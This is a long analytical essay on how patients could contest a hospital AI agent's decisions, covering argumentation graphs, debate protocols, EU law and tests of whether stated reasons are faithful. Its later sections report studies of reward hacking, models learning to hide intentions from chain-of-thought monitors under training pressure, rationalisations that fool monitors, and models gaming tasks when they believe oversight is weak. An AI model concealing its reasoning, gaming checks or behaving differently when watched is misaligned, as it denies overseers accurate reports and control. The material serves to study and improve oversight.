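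In the other version, the log has no such entry. The agent may say that it rang the switchboard, but the patient can ask why anyone should believe that, and the hospital has no evidence to offer. The hospital must then retract its statement that somebody checked. Unless it can defend relying on a name and a ward alone, it must also retract the claim that the agent had good reason to think the caller was a treating clinician, and then the claim that the release was justified. The patient wins without having shown that the caller was an impostor. The hospital's finding should therefore be that the agent released the list without adequate grounds for believing the caller.

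### Who has to prove what

The same facts can produce the opposite result if the patient has to speak first. If the patient opens by claiming that nobody checked, the hospital can ask why, and the patient, who has no answer, would have to retract the claim under the protocol. The hospital has the call log, so it should bear the burden of proof whoever speaks first.

In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (2025), Dignum, Michael and colleagues get much the same effect by making the organisation speak first. They distinguish three kinds of argument:

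- A supposition states a conclusion without evidence, such as "the release was justified".
- An association argument supports a conclusion with premises, each of which starts out as a supposition.
- A perception argument rests on the data that the system used, such as an entry in the call log.

Suppositions are generally the weakest arguments, and arguments from perception the strongest. The other side can dispute a supposition just by supposing the opposite, which has the same effect as asking why. The patient can therefore dispute "somebody checked" without offering evidence, and the hospital then has to produce the log entry.

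This rule helps the patient when the hospital has the evidence, but it could let a patient dispute every premise in turn, including that the phone rang. A reviewer could require a reason for disputing a fact the log supports. A missing log should still count against the hospital, because otherwise the hospital would do better in disputes if it kept fewer records.

The hospital also has to decide how to treat statements that a patient doesn't challenge. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) treats unchallenged statements as agreed once the dialogue ends. That is reasonable among experts working on a shared problem, but a patient may leave a statement unchallenged because they don't understand it. The hospital should therefore record the statement as unchallenged rather than as agreed, and let the patient return to it if new evidence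 turns up.

### Testing the decision against the hospital's own rules

Dignum and colleagues want the organisation to show that both the decision and its explanation comply with whatever laws, standards or internal policies apply. They give the example of a bank that refuses a loan and explains that it considered the applicant's age. The explanation may be true, but it does not justify the refusal under anti-discrimination law. The bank would have to connect its explanation to a permissible rule, such as one requiring a loan to end before the borrower retires.

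An honest explanation can therefore give the patient a reason to win. If the agent released the list because the caller sounded frightened, and hospital policy requires a confirmed identity, the explanation itself shows a breach. The method treats the agent as a black box and looks only at its inputs and outputs, so the hospital could use it with a language model that it cannot inspect. The patient may challenge the input, the output or the system that connects them. Dignum and colleagues list seven kinds of argument that an objector might use, which in the hospital could look like this:

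| Basis of the objection | What the patient might say |
|---|---|
| A value | The release gave too little weight to my privacy |
| A norm | Your policy requires a call-back |
| A factual error | Your records say I was unconscious, but I was awake |
| A rule wrongly chosen or applied | You used the emergency policy for a routine injection |
| A wrong classification | You counted a visiting researcher as a treating clinician |
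| A similar case | The agent refused the same request last month |
| A counterexample | You say there was no other way, but the doctor had another drug |

The list is open-ended. An organisation that wanted software to settle disputes would need a fixed list of the arguments and evidence it accepts, and Dignum and colleagues say people should be able to contest that list too.

A patient who accepts all the facts may still want to know why the agent had a duty to disclose when N1 forbade it. *Towards Deontic Explanations Through Dialogue* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2024) designs dialogues for questions of the form "why this duty, despite that one?" A successful answer must defend an argument for the duty against every objection, show that the two duties really conflict, and defeat the argument for the other duty, all without relying on incompatible reasons. An agent that only recited N2 would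 fail because it would not have explained why it did not follow N1. The paper's version has no ranking of norms, so the hospital would need to add N2 > N1. Without that ranking, the dialogue could show that releasing the list was a defensible choice, but not that it was the only one.

The evidence in the log can also be wrong. Huang and Grote point out that some errors originate outside the model's own logic. For example, the agent might have followed every rule while the switchboard's directory still listed a doctor who had left. Dignum and colleagues allow people to dispute perception arguments in such cases, but the hospital should make this easy, because otherwise its own data would take precedence over the patient's word by default. Their paper is a proposal and reports no trial, although a prototype arbitrator based on these ideas exists.

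### When the dispute ends

In Dignum and colleagues' method, the verdict switches back and forth as each side adds an argument, and the dispute ends when one side cannot produce a strong enough reply. If that side is the hospital, the appeal succeeds. The result can create new obligations, such as a duty to correct the record.

Robinson and colleagues' debates end when a speaker concedes the opponent's original claim or retracts their own. Debates that reach 40 turns, or 30 minutes if a person is taking part, end in a draw. The inquiry game for experts ends with a vote, but any participant can refuse consent and send the discussion back a stage. In a complaint, that would let the hospital delay until the patient gave up. A deadline is safer, and the hospital should lose if it has not justified the release by then.

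Somebody also has to judge whether a side has lost, and the records agent should not do this for itself. Robinson and colleagues ran 192 debates on British politics among 13 students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, and each language model decided whether it had conceded or retracted. They ranked the speakers by debate results and, separately, by which excerpts 3,234 readers found more persuasive. The nine systems took the top nine places for persuasiveness, but a student ranked first by debate results and five students were in the top ten.

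The researchers conclude that the models were better at sounding persuasive than at arguing well. The study does show that the two rankings differ, but the ranking based on results also depends on how readily each model concedes, so a model that rarely concedes could do well with bad arguments. Only 48 of the debates involved a person, and newer models may argue better. For a hospital, a fluent defence of the release is little evidence that the release was right, so a separate reviewer should apply the protocol's rules.

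### Correcting one case or the rule behind it

If the patient wins because nobody checked the caller, the hospital can make a local correction by changing its finding about that call and apologising. But the agent would still accept the next caller who gave a name and a ward. To prevent that, the hospital has to make a global correction by changing C1 so that a name and a ward identify a caller only after a call-back. Dignum and colleagues link local changes to appeals by the people affected and global ones to audits by authorised third parties. But a single appeal can reveal a fault in a rule, so the hospital should send every successful appeal to the people who maintain the rules.

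Most systems that build argument graphs with language models support only local corrections. ArgLLM, for example, builds a new graph for each claim, so a user's correction doesn't carry over to the next claim. *ArgLLM-App*, its web interface, lets users change the confidence in an argument with a slider, or add a supporting or attacking argument, and then recalculates the verdict. Users can make these changes on a drawing of the graph or in a chat, and can upload documents for the model to use. To avoid overloading users, the generated graphs have at most two levels of arguments, with up to four supporting and four attacking any argument. The patient could add C and immediately see how much it mattered, but the next patient would have to add it again.

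### ArgEval, which keeps the graph

ArgEval, by Dejl and colleagues, makes global corrections possible by building its argument graphs before any case arrives. They tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. It works in two stages:

1. A language model reads the policy documents, here four clinical guidelines, and lists the available options. For each option it writes arguments for and against, gives each argument a base score, and attaches a condition stating which patients the argument applies to.
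2. When a case arrives, a language model extracts the patient's details. Ordinary software removes every argument whose condition is not met, along with any arguments that depend on it, and computes the option's strength with DF-QuAD.

The guidelines yielded 179 treatments, and the researchers kept nine common ones that were not combinations. They then wrote 360 patient descriptions by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five levels of general fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes. They included sex, which should have made no difference, to test whether irrelevant details would mislead the systems. They labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, using a set of rules that an oncologist had helped write and had reviewed. This produced 3,240 labels.

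The comparison included direct prompting, where the model read the guidelines and the patient's description and gave each treatment a score, and a version of ArgLLM adapted to the same task. The match rate is the share of scores that agreed with the labels:

| Method | Match rate, gpt-oss-20b | Match rate, Qwen3-30B | Tokens generated, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.88 | 0.86 | 5.4 to 6.6 |
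| Adapted ArgLLM, four variants | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.86 | 19.9 to 25.8 |
| ArgEval, eight variants | 0.44 to 0.85 | 0.63 to 0.88 | 0.6 to 2.3 |

ArgEval's best variant was slightly more accurate than direct prompting. Every variant generated less than half as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as any run of direct prompting, because ArgEval reasons about the guidelines once instead of once per patient. The difference would grow with the number of patients.

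The worst variant shows the danger of a shared graph, since any mistake in it affects every patient. ArgEval did worse when the model chose the treatment's base score than when the score started at a neutral 0.5, in all eight pairs of variants that differed only in this way. Estimating the base score had helped ArgLLM, but there the model was judging one specific claim. In ArgEval, a treatment that is good for most patients gets a high score, which counts in its favour even for a patient it could harm. Giving the model a set of critical questions about benefits, risks and alternatives raised the match rate in six of eight pairs and lowered it in the other two. A hospital would have to find the right combination of settings by testing on labelled cases, so the best of the 16 results is an optimistic estimate of what it would get.

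The match rate is also lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", one from 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe", and one from 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended". If the ends of the ranges count, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. ArgEval with a neutral base score gives exactly 0.5 to any treatment for which no argument applies, so the overlap may have raised the match rates of its better variants. Dejl and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked the treatments, and giving every treatment the same score would not help there. The variant with the best match rate scored 0.977 out of 1 on ranking, compared with 0.953 for direct prompting with the same model.

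To test global correction, the researchers took a variant with a middling match rate of 0.80 and looked at its advice for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. It ranked an unsuitable dose of radiotherapy and an unsuitable operation above a drug the patient could have had. They made two corrections:

- The graph for the higher dose already contained the argument that older patients usually do better with a lower one, but the arguments for the higher dose outweighed it. They adjusted the base scores slightly until the treatment fell just below 0.5.
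- The graph for surgery already listed the right reasons against operating, but the model had not realised that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus. They rewrote the descriptions of two of the details it had to extract.

The match rate on the whole dataset rose from 0.80 to 0.88, or about 250 more labels out of 3,240, which is a large gain from looking at one patient. But the researchers knew the correct labels, and the 360 patients were combinations of the same few details, so many shared this patient's age or tumour location. Real patients vary more, and a correction that is right for one may be wrong for another who has similar recorded details.

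A mistaken correction would also affect every later case. If an angry patient persuaded the hospital to require two independent call-backs, doctors in real emergencies might get an answer too late. The hospital should therefore settle the individual complaint promptly, but test any proposed change to the rule on past calls before adopting it.

### Changing the weights to get a result

A person who wants a different verdict could also ask which changes would produce it. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) give each arrow in a graph a weight between 0 and 1, and multiply an argument's strength by that weight before applying it to the argument the arrow points to. A user chooses a strength for the main claim, and an algorithm looks for weights that produce it. The algorithm measures how sensitive the claim's strength is to each weight, adjusts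 all the weights slightly to bring that strength closer to the user's choice, and repeats until the difference is within 0.01.

In the hospital's graph, the claim that the release was right had a strength of 0.572 under DF-QuAD. Suppose all four arrows start with a weight of 1. The claim's sensitivity to each is:

| Arrow | Sensitivity of the claim |
|---|---|
| B (a clinician needs the list) supports the claim | +0.372 |
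| A (the patient has not consented) attacks the claim | −0.300 |
| D (the switchboard confirmed the caller) attacks C | +0.252 |
| C (nobody checked) attacks B | −0.028 |

This helps a patient decide what to dispute. Arguing that C deserves more weight would hardly affect the verdict while D stands, but casting doubt on how well D counters C could change it.

Someone who has no argument can also use the method. Yin and colleagues prove that a user can reach any strength between a minimum and a maximum by changing only the weights. Setting all supports to 1 and all attacks to 0 gives the maximum. In the hospital's graph, the claim can take any value from 0.2 to 0.9, so either side can get the verdict it wants without adding a fact or refuting an argument. The change doesn't have to be obvious. Lowering the weight of B's support from 1 to 0.8 brings the claim down to 0.498, just below the threshold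 of 0.5.

The algorithm takes the desired strength as given. This is reasonable for a film recommender, one of the uses Yin and colleagues have in mind, because it should match its user's taste and nobody else loses if it lowers a film's score to do so. In a dispute between a patient and a hospital, someone must decide whether the desired result is right. The hospital should accept a change of weight only with a reason that the other side can answer, and should then use the new weight in every similar case, including those where it counts against the hospital.

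The algorithm reached the target on every artificial graph tested, including graphs shaped like recommender systems with up to 100 arguments, where it took less than 1.5 seconds on average. The targets were all halfway between the minimum and maximum, so the experiment doesn't show how well the algorithm works with more extreme ones.

### Two models arguing before a judge

In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The aim is to help people supervise systems whose work they could not check alone. The judge decides how to weigh the arguments, and no formal semantics computes the result. Theorists have designed rules for debaters and judges that provably lead to correct verdicts under stated assumptions, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) continues that work.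 In ordinary debates, though, the judge can make a mistake that cannot be traced to a step in a calculation.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements over three turns each. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with the right general belief about the topic, to see whether debate corrected people or misled them. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards (p = .028). When a single model argued for one answer and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% afterwards).

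People judging on their own were still wrong more than two times in five after a debate. A weighted vote among several people was more accurate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker language models gained little as judges in most settings. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not statistically significant. A hospital that wanted to replace its reviewers with a cheaper model would have to test that model first.

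*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, helps explain when debate works. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the other two pairings, judges tended to summarise the critic's disagreement as testimony. This explanation is plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

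Further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable benefit, so the hospital might get most of the benefit by asking an independent model for one critique of each release. The reviewer would then have to open the call log, because a critique such as "nobody checked" may be mistaken. The hospital could also add the critique to the argument graph. The graph would then include objections that nobody else had thought of, and the patient would still get a verdict that anyone could recompute.

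### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When an organisation relies on a contract or on explicit consent to make such a decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Dignum and colleagues note that the GDPR prescribes no procedure for contesting a decision and does not settle whether the system or the organisation should justify it. A dialogue protocol could fill that gap.

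The patient might struggle to rely on Article 22, because the hospital could argue that releasing an allergy list had no significant effect, or that a duty manager had approved it. The second argument is weaker if the manager approves whatever the agent proposes. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* discusses the SCHUFA case of December 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it.Therefore, having a person involved elsewhere in the process does not necessarily exempt a decision from Article 22.

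In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the court added detail on what an explanation must contain. According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, an organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A general account of how language models work would not meet that standard. The ruling concerns the right to information under Article 15, and the patient would need that information before contesting anything.

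Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including what part the system played. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that this right applies even when a person makes the final decision, and that it supplements the GDPR. But it doesn't include a right to have the decision changed. It also covers only systems listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, and an agent that only answers requests for records may not be among them.

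The AI Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), but an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The new date for systems in Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those rules, which suggests that it already applies. An organisation could argue that the Article 86 right depends on a category of system whose rules are not yet in force. Until a court or an amendment settles this, the hospital would do better to offer explanations and appeals under its own policy.

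### Whether people can use these methods

User studies of contestation seem to be scarce. *ArgLLM-App* reports none, and Dejl and colleagues and Yin and colleagues leave them to future work. Freiesleben and colleagues find that even technical papers rarely deal with contestability in detail. Carro and colleagues' experiments come closest, but participants judged other people's questions and had no complaint of their own. The students in Robinson and colleagues' study argued under a protocol, but about politics and in roles the researchers assigned.

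*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) examines who contests AI systems and how institutions respond, and finds that success in practice is often partial, reversible or limited in scope. A hospital might, for example, apologise to one patient but leave C1 unchanged, or tighten C1 and then quietly relax it when doctors complain about delays.

A useful study would give people realistic complaints to pursue against a records agent. Some complaints would be justified and some not, and participants wouldn't be told which were which. The study would count how many of each kind succeeded through a dialogue protocol, an editable argument graph, and an ordinary letter to the hospital. Raising the success rate of justified complaints would mean little if unjustified ones succeeded just as often. The study should also include people who are ill, tired or unused to formal argument, as hospital patients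 often are, and record who gives up before getting a verdict.

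## Checking that the stated reasons are the real ones

Refuting a reason achieves little if the reason made no difference to the decision. Suppose the hospital tells the patient that the agent released the allergy list because the switchboard had confirmed the caller. The patient shows that the confirmation was worthless, and the hospital tightens its rule on call-backs. If the agent really released the list because the caller sounded frightened, the next impostor who sounds frightened may get a list too. The hospital therefore needs a faithful explanation, one that states what actually produced the decision, and a way to test whether an explanation is faithful.

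### What an argument graph explains

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from argument graphs as "faithful by construction". They contrast these with a language model's written reasoning, which can leave out factors that affected the answer. In their comparison of methods, they credit ArgLLM, ArgRAG and their own ArgEval with faithful explanations, but not language models used directly.

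The claim is true of the computed verdict. DF-QuAD uses only the graph's arguments, arrows and base scores to calculate a strength of 0.572 for "the release was right".

### Where the arguments and scores came from

That guarantee applies only after a language model has written and rated the arguments and, in ArgEval, extracted the details of the case. For example, one argument against a brain tumour treatment applies if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain or if the patient's general fitness score is below 50. If the model misreads the score in the notes, the argument can drop out of the graph, and the explanation will still match the calculation.

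An influence on a score is even harder to detect. The model rated A, the argument from the patient's lack of consent, at 0.6. Suppose it would have rated A at 0.8 if the caller had sounded calm. The claim's strength would then have been 0.472, and the agent would have withheld the list. In that case, the caller's fear changed the decision but appears nowhere in the graph. The graph would look the same if the model had first decided to release the list and then chosen scores to support that decision.

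The patient can still argue that 0.6 is too low, whatever caused it, and may win. But the hospital needs to know the cause, because correcting this one score won't stop another frightened caller from lowering the next one. For an argument like A, which comes up in every disclosure without consent, the hospital could set the base score in its policy instead of letting the model choose it.

### When the agent acts by another route

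A graph explains an action only if the action depended on the graph's result. Suppose the agent writes a graph for the file, but its language model can open and send records regardless of that result. The graph would then explain the release no better than one built after the patient complained, even if it matched the agent's actions on most nights and so looked like the reason for them.

The hospital can make the verdict control access to the allergy list by having separate software open the list only after the calculation reaches 0.5. This works only if the agent doesn't already have the information. If it has read the whole record, it can answer "Is he allergic to penicillin?" without requesting the list, and the software can't prevent that. Even when the block works, the graph explains only why the agent was able to release the list. If the agent was also free to refuse, its choice to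 release the list needs a further explanation.

### Whether written reasoning shows what drives an answer

The obvious place to look for why a model rated A at 0.6 is the reasoning it wrote before giving the score. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) hoped that language-model agents could offer "robust and veridical justifications" in this way. Earlier systems learned to predict people's moral judgments, so the only justification for a verdict was that the system predicted well. A language model could instead write down the morally relevant features of a situation and then decide based on them.

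This assumes that the model bases its decision on the features it writes down. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) reviews several studies that cast doubt on that assumption. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models could rationalise answers that came from biases planted by the experimenters, without mentioning the biases. Lanham and colleagues found in the same year that more capable models gave less faithful reasoning. In 2025, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned reasoning models on narrow kinds of malicious behaviour. In their reasoning, the models sometimes planned deception openly and sometimes gave harmless-sounding rationalisations that monitors missed. The 2023 results are about much older models, but Dejl and colleagues cite a 2025 study that also found that models' reasoning left out factors that affected the output.

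Written reasoning can still reveal a lot. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, on coding tasks to detect reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. This works only if the model often writes down what it is about to do, and training can change how often it does.

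### What happens when training penalises the reasoning

In the same paper, OpenAI tried using the monitor's judgments as part of the training reward. A little of this training could produce more capable and better aligned agents. But *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, reports that under enough pressure the models learned to hide their intentions in the written reasoning.

Google later got a similar result by mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

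| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who counted only the hacking-related terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent.

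In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. It was a single small run and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the direction of the change matches OpenAI's finding. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

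A hospital could make the same mistake with good intentions. If reviewers kept finding "the caller sounds frightened" in the agent's reasoning, and the supplier trained the agent to stop writing it, callers' fear might still influence the agent without appearing in its reasoning. The hospital should correct the action, for example by blocking any release before a call-back, and leave the reasoning alone.

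Clean reasoning may be a poor sign. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo describes research in which a model's true incentives drifted away from its stated values. The further they drifted, the more the model rationalised in its reasoning and the better it fooled monitors. Schoen finds messy, jargon-filled reasoning more reassuring than most people would.

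### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

The hospital may not be able to see the reasoning at all. Of the models that Henselmans and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 returned its reasoning in encrypted form, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only summaries. Henselmans and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Panfilov and colleagues, which found that such summaries can misrepresent the reasoning. The summary a reviewer reads may therefore be inaccurate, and the reasoning behind it may also have left out what mattered.

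Some of a model's reasoning may never become text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. *anthropic has some alignment problems* relays a report in The Information that OpenAI uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more computation internally before it writes anything. The technique can make written reasoning less faithful, though the report mentions no problem with Astra in practice. Before it buys an agent, a hospital should find out what reasoning its reviewers will be able to read, because it can't recover unwritten reasoning after a complaint.

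### Nine models answer critical questions

Henselmans and colleagues also ran an experiment of their own. They asked whether a model's reasons hold up under questioning, which is easier to test than whether those reasons caused the answer. They took 200 moral dilemmas from the part of the MoralChoice benchmark where no option is clearly right, and removed the two suggested actions so that the models had to give open-ended verdicts. Each model went through four steps:

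1. The model gave a verdict. The researchers collected the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the justification it presented afterwards.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argumentation scheme in each text, usually from a list of 13, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions, once in defence of its reasoning and once in defence of its justification.
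4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately scored each defence.

The scores follow the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria for a good argument. Its premises should be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and, taken together, sufficient grounds for it. The judges applied these criteria to each answer and to the defence as a whole. On each criterion, a defence scored 0 if it did not meet it, 0.5 if it partly did and 1 if it fully did. Two judges scored each of the study's 3,389 defences, which produced 6,778 scored answers.

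| Model | Average score | Failed at least one criterion | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Reasoning encrypted |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
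| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |

Most models defended themselves well. Their answers were nearly always relevant and their claims usually reasonable. When they failed, it was mostly because their reasons were not enough to support the conclusion. This counts against the idea that models only imitate moral argument and fail as soon as someone questions a particular step, but it does not show that the reasons they defended produced the verdict. A capable model could defend a reason it made up a moment earlier, and Henselmans and colleagues cite evidence that leading systems are now more persuasive than expert human debaters.

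### Reasoning and justification compared

The reasoning scored higher on defensibility than the polished justification in all eight models where the researchers could compare the two. The differences were small, around 0.02 to 0.04 on most criteria. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that models write justifications in a style meant for users, which tends to leave out trade-offs and possible failures.

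The advantage may also come from the extra text a model could see when it defended its reasoning. The researchers pasted the reasoning back into the conversation, where the justification was already visible, whereas a model defending its justification could see only the justification. Length alone does not seem to explain the advantage, because the summary of Claude's reasoning did better than its justification despite being shorter. The researchers acknowledge that they have not ruled out an effect from pasting the reasoning back in.

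For each of the eight models, the kind of argument also differed between the reasoning and the justification on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Most arguments in both were that an action was right because it served a value, but the share of these fell from about 72% in the reasoning to 67% in the justifications. The share of arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. The records agent might, for example, reason that it owes the patient protection, and then tell the patient that releasing the list prevented an allergic reaction.

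Those two statements could express the same judgment, so a change of scheme is not necessarily dishonest. But they are open to different objections. The patient could refute the statement about consequences by showing that the doctor never gave the drug, but this would not refute the reason about protection. Some of the changes may also come from the classifier, since only one model identified the schemes and it could have labelled similar arguments differently.

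### The outliers and the judges

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for 67.8% of the failures. Llama's result is partly a technical fault, because it often ignored the required answer format and the software then treated its whole first response as reasoning. Claude's result is harder to explain, because its average score was the same as DeepSeek's. Its claims were acceptable and relevant, but in 51.1% of cases its defence as a whole did not sufficiently support its position.

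Hedging seems to be part of the reason. Poorly grounded defences were about as long as well-grounded ones (a median of 738 words against 767), but they used words such as "might" and "could" about 50% more often. Claude expressed doubt in the first person, with phrases such as "I believe" or "unclear", in 34.8% of its defences, against 17.4% for the other models.

Claude was also a judge, and it alone chose the critical questions. Henselmans and colleagues checked whether this had distorted Claude's results and found that GPT-5.4, the other judge, failed Claude's defences at almost the same rate as Claude did. However, the two judges often failed different defences, disagreeing about 29.0% of Claude's and 30.3% of Llama's, but only 0.5% of GPT-5.4's.

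Across all the models, the judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and a person settled the other 352. Agreement was high partly because failures were rare. If each judge had failed defences at random at the overall rate of 18.2%, they would still have agreed about 70% of the time. The actual agreement is well above chance, but it is weakest for the two models with the most surprising results. A hospital that used models to review its agent's explanations should have people check a sample of the agreed verdicts as well as the disputed ones, because two judges can make the same mistake.

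### Whether retreating is a fault

In the failing defences, the model seldom contradicted itself or abandoned its original argument; this happened in only 2.1% of the scored answers. More often, it added conditions after the critical questions without openly withdrawing anything. Adding conditions counts as weakness in the scoring. Henselmans and colleagues think it looks more like evasion than principled concession, but they doubt that it should always count as a fault.

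Their doubt is about the setting. The dilemmas involve no affected person who could accept or reject an answer, so a model that narrows its claim seems only to weaken its position. In a real dispute, narrowing a claim can bring the sides closer to agreement. If the patient shows that the switchboard's directory was out of date, the agent should stop claiming that somebody had confirmed the caller. If it kept defending the claim, it would look more stable but be less useful to the patient.

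The scores cannot show whether the model retreated for good reason or to evade the objection. The researchers searched for phrases such as "you're right" and "on reflection", but 96.7% of the defences contained none, so the wording could not show this either. They call for tests in which the model has a role and a responsibility, and an affected party can respond to its concessions. Until such tests exist, a hospital should not choose an agent because it holds its position. It could run its own test in which half of the objections come with decisive evidence and the rest with none. A good agent should give way when there is evidence and hold its position otherwise.

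### Removing an argument

The hospital can also test whether its own agent's stated reasons matter. The simplest test is to remove an argument and see whether the action changes. With the DF-QuAD graph from the doctor's call and a threshold of 0.5, the hospital can predict the result:

| Argument removed | Strength of the claim that release was right | Expected action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.572 | Release |
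| A (no consent) | 0.872 | Release |
| B (a clinician needs the list) | 0.200 | Withhold |
| C (nobody checked) | 0.600 | Release |
| D (the switchboard confirmed the caller) | 0.320 | Withhold |

If the hospital removes B or D and the agent still releases the list, the agent's action doesn't depend on the verdict, and the hospital should look for what else led to the release. The hospital would learn very little from removing A or C, because the agent should still release the list. The test should use a copy of the system with invented patients, because an agent that fails will disclose the list.

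Passing this test shows that the agent follows the graph. It doesn't show why the model gave D a score of 0.9, because the removal would affect the formula's output in the same way however the score was produced.

The test is harder to interpret when a language model decides by reading the reasons. If the hospital deletes the sentence about the switchboard from the model's reasoning but leaves the call log in the prompt, the model can work the reason out again. Removing the log entry too would prevent this, but the hospital would then be testing whether the fact matters rather than whether the sentence does. The action may also stay the same because the model had another reason that was enough by itself. Since a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, the hospital should also run the model many times with nothing deleted to see how often the action changes anyway.

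### Changing a fact that should not matter

The hospital can look for influences missing from the stated reasons by reusing the paired calls from its tests of norm conflicts. The calls in each pair differ only in something irrelevant, such as how upset the caller sounds. The hospital should compare the base scores as well as the actions, because a change from 0.8 to 0.6 may reverse the verdict in some cases but not in others.

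Suppose the agent's action changes in 3% of pairs when the hospital runs the same transcript twice, and in 15% when the caller's tone changes. Tone is then affecting the agent, and if its stated reasons never mention tone in those cases, they are incomplete. The hospital has found a specific fault it can correct.

Finding no changes proves less than finding one. If the decision changes in none of 100 pairs, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3%, or 30 calls in a month with 1,000. The test also covers only the influences someone thought to vary. And people can disagree about which influences are irrelevant. For example, a caller's hesitation over the name of the ward might be good evidence that the caller is an impostor.

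One fact to vary is whether the agent expects anyone to check its work. *why do models task game*, a study of models that exploit flaws in their tasks, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's decision to exploit a flaw depended causally on its beliefs about oversight and about how capable the grader was. The hospital could state in half of its test prompts that an auditor reads every release, and not mention auditing in the rest. If the agent calls the ward back only when it expects an audit, then concern for the patient's privacy does not fully explain the call-backs. The hospital's other tests may then also make the agent look better than it is, if it can recognise them as tests.

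### Comparing reasons given before and after acting

The hospital can record the agent's reasons before it acts and ask for them again afterwards, as Henselmans and colleagues did with verdicts. The earlier record needs a time stamp and must be stored where the agent cannot edit it. A reviewer can then list the reasons that appear in only one of the two accounts.

This comparison can sometimes rule out a reason. If the agent released the list at 2.14 and the switchboard confirmed the caller at 2.30, the confirmation cannot have caused the release, even if the agent cites it the next morning. Most differences are harder to interpret. If a reason appears only in the later account, the agent may have invented it, or it may have influenced the model without appearing in the first account. A reason missing from the later account may have been a minor one that the agent dropped to keep its answer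 short.

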